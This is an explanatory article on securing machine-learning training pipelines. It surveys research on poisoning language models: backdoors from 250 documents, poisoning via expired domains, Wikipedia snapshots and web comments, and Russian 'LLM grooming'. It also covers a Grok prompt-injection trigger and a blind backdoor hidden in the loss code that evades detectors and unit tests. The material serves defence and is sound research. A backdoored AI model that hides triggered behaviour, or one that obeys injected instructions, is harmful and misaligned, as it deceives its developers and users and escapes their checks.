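# Securing machine-learning training pipelines against poisoning and compromise

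## What a training pipeline is and how it can be attacked

A training pipeline is the sequence of steps, systems and people that turns raw data and code into a trained machine-learning model ready for release. For a language model, it starts with text from the web and ends with large files holding the weights, the numbers that the model learned. Each step takes in files from the step before and passes files on to the next. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), calls any such file an artifact. An artifact may be a dataset, a code library, a container image (a packaged software environment) or a model.

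Someone who alters one of these artifacts can alter the final model. Ordinary software has the same weakness. In 2020 intruders slipped malicious code into the update process of SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and opened backdoors at thousands of companies and in the US government. Training pipelines run on ordinary software, so they inherit that problem. They also depend on datasets too large for anyone to read and on weights that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. The natural places to catch an alteration are the handover points, where an artifact moves from one team, system or level of trust to another and someone can check it before accepting it.

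### One model, from crawl to release

Leading AI companies publish little about how they build their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished weights. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, is therefore a convenient example. Commercial pipelines are larger and closed, but the order of the stages is common, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists checkpoints from the same sequence.

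About three quarters of Olmo 3's pre-training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team used 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which held 252.6 billion documents, and added PDFs from its own crawler, code from GitHub, mathematical pages and Wikipedia. Anyone with a website or a GitHub account can add content to sources like these without touching the laboratory's systems. Intermediaries can also alter the text before it reaches the laboratory. For some of the snapshots, the team used text that another project, DCLM, had already extracted. The first handover point comes when the collected files enter the developer's own storage.

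Filtering then removed most of the collection. Blocklists and rules about length, symbols, repetition and language cut the web documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier scored those for quality, and a sampling recipe set how much of each topic and quality band went into the training mixture. The artifacts at this stage are the cleaned dataset, the filter code, the classifier and the recipe, and the developer's engineers and automated jobs can write to all of them. The filters are designed to remove junk, so they are unlikely to stop an attacker who writes decent prose. Removing duplicates might even help an attacker. Among near-identical pages the Olmo team kept the most recently crawled, so a slightly altered copy of a well-known page could displace the original. An intruder could also change the recipe to raise the share of a compromised source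 in the mixture without altering any document, according to *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The dataset next passes from the data team to the training cluster, and at that handover the developer can freeze it and record exactly what is in it.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. Olmo 3 32B trained on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for about 45 days on up to 1,024 processors, followed by two short stages on specialised data and long documents. The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which the run can resume after a crash. Many people and programs can influence this stage, including anyone who can change the training code or its settings, anyone who can write to checkpoint storage, and every outside package that the code imports. *The Grand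 Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects typical of an AI system. The projects named 4,664 packages directly, and indirect dependencies brought the total to 11,508. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that restarting a long run is expensive, so many training libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a job that is already running. This gives an attacker more ways to interfere than an ordinary software build would.

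The base checkpoint then goes to post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. A different team with separate storage usually runs this stage. Olmo 3 Think learned first from worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. These datasets are small next to the pre-training corpus, and other models generated part of them. The models that generate examples, any people the developer employs to rate answers, and whoever maintains the scoring code can therefore all influence what the model learns. The Olmo team ran each step several times with different settings, which leaves many candidate checkpoints on disk. Selecting one of them for evaluation is the handover point.

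Evaluation produces the scores used to decide whether to release a model. Its artifacts are the test questions, the evaluation code, the results and the thresholds a model must pass. Anyone who can edit any of these can get a bad model approved without changing its weights. The approved files then go into a model registry, software that stores versions of models and tracks which one is current. The Hugging Face Hub is the best-known public registry. Accounts with publishing rights can write to a registry, and so can CI/CD systems, which automatically test, build and publish software. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that a single CI/CD system may hold credentials for package registries, model registries and production machines.

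Release is the last handover point, and the user is responsible for the check there. For *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), researchers downloaded a series of Olmo checkpoints from Hugging Face at their default revisions. The files behind a default revision can change, so the researchers also recorded each checkpoint's snapshot hash, which identifies the exact version they used.

### Poisoning, backdoors and theft

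Poisoning means tampering with a model before or during its production so that it behaves as the attacker wants. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights directly or swaps in a different model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines both in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. In code poisoning, the attacker alters the training code or its libraries rather than the data or weights, so that clean data produces a compromised model. Stokes, England and Kane call this software poisoning in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, and count packages and containers as targets along with source code.

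Attackers with the same access can have different goals. One may want the model to work badly. Another may want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase or a small mark in an image. A backdoored model passes normal tests because they do not contain the trigger. To use the backdoor, the attacker must get the trigger into the model's input after release, which NIST treats as a second capability in addition to influence over training. This is easy with a public chatbot, since anyone can type to it. A related but more ambitious goal is a secret loyalty, a trained disposition to advance one actor's interests while hiding this from the developer and users.

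An attacker may also want to steal the model's weights or the passwords and access keys that protect the pipeline. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms around a model to conventional cybersecurity, which is sensible for a catalogue, but in a pipeline these attacks can overlap with poisoning. A malicious package on a training machine may be able to both copy the access keys and rewrite the dataset. The attackers who compromised the LiteLLM package in 2026 tried to steal keys.

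Security engineers distinguish between an artifact's integrity, which means that nobody has altered it without permission, and its confidentiality, which means that nobody has read or copied it without permission. Olmo 3's weights and training data are public, so they don't need confidentiality, but a user still needs to know that the files are the ones the laboratory made. A thief who copies secret weights violates their confidentiality but leaves the originals unchanged. Encryption and limits on reading protect confidentiality, while integrity depends on limits on writing and on checks that reveal changes. A failure of one often leads to a failure of the other, because a stolen key may carry permission to write.

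Integrity is harder to confirm for a model than for ordinary software. An analyst who suspects a program can read its source or take the compiled version apart to work out what it does, but can't do the same with a model's weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe models as opaque programs, which people can understand only in part, by watching how they respond to a small fraction of all possible inputs. With some software, an independent party can also detect tampering by rebuilding the program from source and comparing the result bit for bit. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that a mismatch between models is not proof of tampering, because two honest training runs of the same large model give different weights. The order of operations on the processors varies, and tiny rounding differences accumulate over millions of steps. Replacing a compromised model is also slow. A software company can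 fix a bad build and issue another the same day, whereas Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days from the start of training to final evaluation, and its makers put the cost of processor time at $2.75 million.

### Four kinds of attacker

The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only publish data. He cannot be sure that a crawler will collect his pages or that the filters will keep them. But he needs no permission to publish, and in one experiment 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

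A supplier provides something that the developer installs or builds on, such as a dataset, a software package, a pre-trained model or rented computing. The developer already trusts what the supplier provides, and one bad release can reach every customer. Even an honest supplier can deliver a bad release if someone has broken into its systems.

An outsider with stolen credentials can do whatever their owner could do, and the system logs will show the owner's name. The damage depends almost entirely on how much access the account had.

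Insiders have legitimate access and know which checks people skip. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an insider who alters a recently saved checkpoint and then forces the run to restart, so training resumes from the altered weights. Long runs crash anyway, so another restart may not attract attention. The coalition also warns about systems that let developers bring local, unreviewed code into a production training run.

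### What each control examines

In code review, a second person reads a proposed code change before it takes effect. The reviewer sees the training scripts, filter rules and settings if these are kept in the reviewed repository. Reviewers do not read the contents of a dataset with billions of documents, and they rarely read the code inside third-party packages.

Access control determines who can use a system and what they can do in it. Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software-security non-profit, recommends separate areas for collecting data, preparing it and training on it, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not gain access to the others. It also recommends that different people write, review and deploy changes to the material that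 shapes an AI agent's behaviour. None of these measures stops a person from misusing access they legitimately have.

Artifact scanning is automated inspection of files for malicious code, known vulnerabilities or unsafe formats. It suits packages and model files, some of which can run code when opened. Scanning outside data is less reliable. Stokes and colleagues note that statistical detectors of poisoned data miss attacks and raise false alarms. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies of eight countries issued in March 2026, advises developers to hold outside data on isolated machines and test it there before letting it into internal systems.

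Integrity checks compare an artifact with a record of what it should be. The record is usually a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. A developer can record a dataset's hash when the dataset is frozen and check that it still matches when training starts. This works only if the attacker cannot also change the recorded hash.

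A digital signature deals with that weakness. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone a matching public key. Software signs the file's hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. In the scheme of Stokes and colleagues, the publisher of a dataset, package or model signs a list of hashes. The recipient checks the signature and then recomputes the hashes before training or using the model. The scheme can process large datasets in chunks.

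Checking a signature cannot detect tampering that happened before signing. If a dataset was already poisoned when its publisher computed the hash, it will still pass the check, as NCSC New Zealand also points out. The same is true of a backdoored model from a legitimate but compromised training cluster.

The table matches the main routes into a pipeline with the controls that bear on them.

| Route | Likely attacker | Controls that apply | What can still get through |
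|---|---|---|---|
| Publish poisoned pages or code for crawlers to collect | Outsider who can only publish | Quarantine, filtering and scanning of outside data | Well-written text that resembles good data |
| Alter a dataset or its sampling recipe in storage | Insider; outsider with stolen credentials | Limits on writing; hashes recorded at the handover point | Changes made before anyone records the hash |
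| Slip malicious code into an outside package | Supplier, or someone who has broken into one | Fixed package versions with known hashes; scanning; least privilege on training machines | A new attack that scanners do not recognise |
| Change the training code | Insider; outsider with stolen credentials | Review by a second person; a ban on unreviewed code in production runs | A harmful change that looks routine |
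| Alter or replace a checkpoint | Insider; outsider with stolen credentials | Limits on writing; signature check before every restart and handover | An attacker who also controls the signing key |
| Supply a tampered pre-trained model | Supplier | Scanning; file formats that cannot run code; publisher's signature | A backdoor in the weights themselves |
| Falsify evaluation results | Insider | Separate roles for training and approval; tamper-evident records | Collusion between the people in those roles |
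| Copy weights or access keys | Any attacker who gains read access | Limits on reading; encryption; short-lived credentials | Theft by someone with permission to read |

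## Poisoned web pages in pre-training data

An attacker who can only publish web pages needs to know how many poisoned documents it takes to teach a model the behaviour he wants, and how many of his documents will end up in its training data. Researchers used to express the first number as a percentage, typically assuming that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. Developers train larger models on more text, so under that assumption an attacker needs more poisoned text for a larger model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, he would need 260 million.

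In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data is the right measure. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

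The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. The usual training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, to see whether dilution alone would weaken the attack. That gave 24 combinations, and they trained three models for each, 72 in all.

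Their main backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document (up to 1,000 characters), then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They chose gibberish because it can be detected right after pre-training. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be detected at that stage, because the model has not yet learned to refuse anything.

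To score the attack, the researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the text it generated next. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, so fluent prose scores low and random strings score high. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents had produced a rise of more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 weren't enough for the attack to succeed at any size. In Anthropic's charts, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240 from 250 documents, and the others ended between roughly 400 and 520. The smallest model was trained on the least clean text, so dilution can't explain its smaller rise.

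The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 420,000. This average is higher than the recipe implies, probably because the random tokens came from a different vocabulary and were split into smaller pieces when the models processed them. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (20 for each of its 13 billion parameters), of which about 0.00016%, or one in every 620,000, were poisoned. For the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. The attack did not weaken between the smallest model and the largest, even though the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20.

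In a second set of experiments, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a three-word trigger, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Again, whether the attack worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into one batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update, made the attack less efficient. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If so, it helps the attacker when poisoned examples are scattered randomly through the training data, as an outsider's pages normally would be.

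Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They fitted a curve to the results:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, so the success rate rises towards 0.86 whatever the value of n. The formula gives an 80% success rate at about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The exact formula deserves little weight because, according to the paper, other equations would fit the same points.

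They also attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. With the 1,000-example dataset, raising the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

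Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the language switch faded slowly over at least 1,700 more steps of clean pre-training. The backdoors faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in, although all had been nearly perfect at first, and the researchers could not explain why. In Llama, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero. Training aimed at the backdoor's behaviour weakened it much faster. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the trigger worked less than 30% of the time. This defence requires knowing what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it.

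Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack. They put the poison directly into the training set, so it never had to be collected by a crawler or get past a filter, and they did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic post-training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters. The main backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety training.

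The experiments also used less training data per parameter than current models do. Olmo 3 32B was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 per parameter, while the experiments used at most 40, and only for the two smallest models. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, 250 would make up less than 0.00001% of Olmo 3's pre-training text, but this extrapolation might fail.

The percentage still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the pre-training text and measured how much worse the models then predicted clean text. The damage followed a power law:

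Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity. The measured values of the exponent a were not whole numbers, although one would expect 2, because a well-trained model is near a minimum of its error, where a small shift raises the error in proportion to the square of the shift. With an exponent of 2, a tenfold cut in poison would cut the damage a hundredfold. The proposed explanation for the measured values is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in the data. In one version of the paper's simplified mathematical model, the exponent is 0.6, so a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage only about fourfold. Even so, the damage depends on ε, and a few hundred documents are a tiny share of a modern training set.

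### Getting the documents into the dataset

Anthropic argues that making sure a particular document ends up in the training set is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. Two years earlier, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had found two cheap ways to get chosen documents into a training set.

One attack exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M consists of about 400 million links to images, each with a caption. Publishers distribute links because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so everyone who uses the dataset must download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve any content at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who built the dataset and the person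 who downloads it see different content at the same address.

Researchers studied ten datasets and found that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar collection. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already lapsed. To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought expired domains from each one and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned an error message instead. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on the result. The model mislabelled an image of their choosing in 60% of attempts. When they tried to get a chosen image classified as obscene, they succeeded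 more than 90% of the time.

The other method needs only a few minutes of control over a page. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to scrape the live site, so developers use its official snapshots. At the time of the study, Wikipedia made a snapshot of the English edition twice a month, and its software worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when the software would reach a given article by checking how long after the start of the previous snapshot it had reached that article, and adding that delay to the start time of the current one. Most of the researchers' predictions were right to within half an hour.

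Volunteers usually reverse vandalism quickly, but about 32% of reversals took more than an hour, and a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. Using 18 months of edit records and making no edits themselves, the researchers estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. Among the other language editions they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. At 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to poison 250 articles. The estimate doesn't account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit, which would probably stop a crude attempt on that scale.

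Hash checks prevent the expired-domain attack. The dataset's maintainer records a hash of each image when collecting it, and the download tool discards any file whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool.

Checking images against their original hashes loses data, because a hash also changes when a website resizes or recompresses a picture. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million available images (62%), presumably almost all harmless. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to a picture, would keep more of them, but an attacker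 can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

Neither method reaches most of the text that language models read. Common Crawl distributes the pages it captured, so a domain that changes hands later does not affect an existing snapshot. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore asked whether an attacker could reach ordinary websites through their comment sections. They split the route into three steps and estimated the odds of each:

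- Of about 182,000 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot, 3.4% had a comment section that the researchers could detect.
- They replaced the comments in their copies of those pages with planted ones, and the usual text-extraction tool kept 71.9% of them.
- Olmo 3's filters then let through 5.5% of the pages that still held a planted comment.

Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. At that rate an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250, which is feasible for software that posts comments automatically.

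The real number could be much lower, because the estimate counts every page without a comment section as a failed attempt, and an attacker would skip those. On the remaining pages the success rate is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so about 6,300 pages would be enough, provided that the sites accept the comments and the crawler visits the pages. On the other hand, the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far less than the 1,680 tokens of a poisoned document in the earlier study, and each sat on a page full of other text. It may therefore take many more than 250 comments to have the same effect as 250 documents. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted comments, and the models came to favour one company over a rival, but they set the amount of poison as a share of the training tokens, so they did not test a constant number of comments.

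They also tried online advertising as a route, but it failed because the main content of the adverts doesn't appear in the plain text that a crawler's tools extract.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They found one domain in Conceptual Captions 3M that had changed both its owner and its images, and it belonged to a speculator showing adverts. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

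Since then, some website owners have begun to feed bad data to AI crawlers on purpose. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes Poison Fountain, a service that produces invented facts, misused programming interfaces and code with broken logic. Owners configure their servers to pass a crawler's requests to the service, so the crawler collects the service's output instead of the real page. This material has no trigger and would mostly lower a model's general quality. If Halder and colleagues are right, lowering general quality requires poisoning a substantial share of the training data, which a few volunteers are unlikely to manage.

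The Pravda network, a larger operation, consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. Its researchers explain this tactic, which they call "LLM grooming", in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, as The Decoder reported. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet in exile.

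Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed that reading in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. From Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites (figures quoted by the University of Technology Sydney, UTS, 2025). The researchers attribute the problem to data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published so little that a chatbot's search finds hardly anything but propaganda. The two tests may be compatible, since NewsGuard asked about stories that the network itself had distributed, and some of those probably fell into data voids.

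Neither result shows what the models learned in training, because a chatbot with web search can repeat an article published that morning. Meduza quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots. The evidence closest to the training pipeline comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research group. The audit found Pravda content in Common Crawl and signs that language models had ingested some of it. Content in Common Crawl may still not reach a model, since developers discard most of the archive.

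The network's claims may also reach training data through more trusted sources. An earlier DFRLab investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found Wikipedia articles that cited the network's domains. An article that relies on these sources may repeat their claims, although a link alone adds none of the network's text to a dataset.

The same confusion between search and training affects a report that xAI's Grok 4 learned a jailbreak trigger, a phrase that makes it ignore its safety training, from public posts. That would be a real case of the attack that Souly and colleagues simulated, but Grok 3 behaved similarly without any poisoned training. *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) relays a demonstration in which someone posted instructions on X together with an unusual keyword. When a user's prompt contained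 the keyword, Grok 3 found the instructions by searching X before answering, and obeyed them.

This looks just like a backdoor from the outside, although the weights never changed. To show that Grok 4 learned its trigger in training, someone would have to get the same response with search switched off. Preferably, they would also find the posts in the training data, which only xAI can check.

### Defences against a few hundred documents

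A filter that removes 95% of poisoned documents can still fail to stop this attack, because the attack's success depends on how many remain. In the experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded. To get down to 100, the developer must remove 90% of the poisoned documents if an attacker gets 1,000 into the crawl, and 99% if the attacker gets 10,000 in.

Accepting only reputable publishers would help, but the developer would lose nearly all of the available data, since Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3. Leaving out comment sections would remove less data and close the route that Graf and colleagues found, though it would also remove some useful discussion. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting material only if it appears on many different websites. Content from the Pravda network would pass that test easily, since its 150 sites carry much the same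 material under different names. The developer would therefore also have to find out which sites have the same owner.

Deduplication had no effect on the planted comments, probably because the pages around them were all different. It would probably do little against the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues either, since each began with a different excerpt and contained different random tokens. It should work better against copied articles, but it normally leaves one copy of each.

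Olmo 3's filters rejected 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also rejected 92.8% of the pages with genuine comments. The filters were mostly discarding web pages in general, and there is little sign that they detected the poison.

Gibberish is easier to catch, and the documents in the 250-document study would probably have scored badly on a quality filter. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. A patient attacker can also run published filters on drafts and post only what passes. No filter that judges a document by its content will stop harmless-looking data that carries hidden traits, which a later section covers.

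A trusted snapshot, even a signed one, protects only against changes made after it was captured. Delaying its release gives moderators time to correct malicious edits. This helps with Wikipedia but not with Common Crawl, which has no moderators. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied the corrections made in that time, it would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% if it waited five minutes.

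Freezing the data also helps the developer look for poison later. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker must act before the developer inspects the dataset and the model. If someone discovers a trigger, the developer can search the frozen dataset for every document that contains it. Without a known trigger, the developer has to find 250 poisoned documents among billions.

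Post-training may remove some of what gets through, but the evidence is mixed on how this changes with model size. Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the planted preference in a 65-million-parameter model and less than 15% in a 709-million-parameter one. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hubinger and others in which backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. The two results may not conflict, because those backdoors had hidden triggers and were added after pre-training, while the planted preference had no hidden trigger and came from pre-training. Neither study followed a triggered backdoor from a public web page through the full training of a large commercial model.

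## A backdoor planted through the training code

A developer could remove every poisoned document from the training data and still end up with a backdoored model if someone had altered the training code. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) planted backdoors by changing only the function that computes the loss, the number that training minimizes. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker adds a few malicious lines to a library or repository that someone else uses for training, and needs to know only the model's task, the general kind of data and the likely model designs.

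The 2020 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* lists code poisoning as a separate class of attack and considers it the one with the widest set of victims. A poisoned library affects everyone who trains with it, whatever data they use, so the harm isn't limited to the users of one dataset.

### How the altered loss works

In ordinary training, the program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs don't match the correct labels. The program then computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Over many steps, the model learns whatever lowers the loss.

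The malicious function computes the normal loss and then does some extra work on the same batch. It copies the inputs, adds a trigger to each copy (a small pattern of pixels, say) and replaces the correct labels with the attacker's. It runs the model on these copies, computes a second loss and returns a weighted sum:

ℓ = α₀ · ℓ_main + α₁ · ℓ_backdoor + α₂ · ℓ_evasion

Here ℓ_main is the ordinary loss on the clean examples, and ℓ_backdoor is the loss on the altered copies, which falls as the model learns to respond to the trigger. The optional last term penalises the features that known backdoor detectors use. The α values weight the terms. The poisoned examples exist only in memory while the program processes the batch, so the dataset on disk never changes and its hash still matches.

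The α values need care. If α₁ is too large, the model gets worse at its real task and someone may notice, and if it is too small, the model never learns the backdoor. An attacker who could watch the run would adjust the values by trial and error. A blind attacker can't, so his code recalculates them during training with an existing technique, the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm. For two losses, it solves this problem:

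minimise ‖α₀ · g_main + α₁ · g_backdoor‖², where α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither is negative

The two g terms are the gradients of the two losses, and the double bars stand for length. The algorithm looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Unless that average has zero length, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. Suppose the gradients are at right angles, with a length of 1 for the main task and 3 for the backdoor. The solution is then α₀ = 0.9 and α₁ = 0.1, and both losses fall at the same rate. With equal weights, the backdoor loss would fall nine times as fast as the main one.

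The extra passes through the model slow training, which might give the attack away. The malicious code can stay inactive until the main loss drops below a set threshold, so the slowdown affects only the later part of the run.

### Images, faces and film reviews

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the attack on four tasks. The figures are rounded.

| Normal task | Hidden behaviour | Normal accuracy, clean model | Normal accuracy, backdoored model | Backdoor success |
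|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories | Give the attacker's label when the trigger pixels are present | 65% | 65% | 99% |
| Read a two-digit number from an image | Add or multiply the digits instead | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Count the people in a photograph | Identify particular people | 87% | 87% | 62% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | Call a review positive if it names a chosen director | 91% | 91% | 98% |

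The ImageNet row comes from a model trained from scratch. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing ImageNet model, using either a single altered pixel or a physical trigger in the scene. Both triggers worked about 99% of the time and reduced normal accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The face experiment had the lowest success rate, but a clean model scored only about 4% on the same hidden task. The experiment also shows that a backdoor can do more than force a wrong answer, since someone who installed the model to count visitors would also be running a covert identification system.

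In the film-review experiment, the trigger was a director's name, which appears in ordinary reviews. Any reviewer who mentioned the director would unknowingly activate the backdoor, so the attacker would not need access to the deployed model.

All four models were classifiers much smaller than Olmo 3. A large language model is trained in several stages with different loss functions, and the experiments do not show whether a backdoor from one stage would survive the next. A second pass through the model would also be harder to hide in a run on a thousand processors, because engineers watch the speed of such runs closely.

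### Why the tests passed

Large software projects run automated tests on every proposed change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined popular training libraries and found that the tests for loss functions checked only the shape of the result, for example that the function returned a single number. The malicious function also returns a single number, so it passes that check. Their malicious change to transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library of language models, passed all of the library's unit tests.

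Those tests leave out the loss value because the correct value depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples and the rounding on a particular processor, so it varies between uncompromised runs. An engineer can write a stricter test by fixing the weights and one small batch, calculating the loss with separately written code, and requiring the two results to agree within a small tolerance. The test should include a well-trained model as well as a fresh one, because the loss on a fresh model is high and malicious code that activates only below a loss threshold would still be inactive.

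Tests of the finished model don't help much either. Accuracy hardly differs between clean and backdoored models, as the table shows. Specialised detectors look for traces of a backdoor in the model itself. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to a given category, and an unusually small patch suggests a trigger. But the attacker can put the detector's criterion into ℓ_evasion and train the model to pass. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* reports that this worked against several detectors. A detector that the attacker didn't know about when writing the code would have a better chance of finding the backdoor.

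### Comparing the computation with a trusted version

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence based on the computational graph, a record of every operation that leads from the inputs and weights to the loss. Training software already builds this graph to calculate gradients. Running the model a second time on altered copies of the inputs adds operations to the graph, and the attacker can't merge them into the legitimate ones. A developer could publish a signed graph of the clean computation and compare the real run with it. This check works even if the malicious source code looks innocent, because it examines the operations the program performs.

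The defence assumes that the attacker can alter only the loss code and that nobody has tampered with the trusted graph. The first assumption is hard to accept for a real pipeline. A malicious data loader, the code that reads examples and assembles them into batches, could swap a few examples for poisoned ones before the model sees them, and the graph would still be identical to the trusted one. Research teams also change their loss functions often, so someone has to approve a new trusted graph each time, and that person faces the same difficulty as a code reviewer. The defence is most useful for a stable loss function that many people share.

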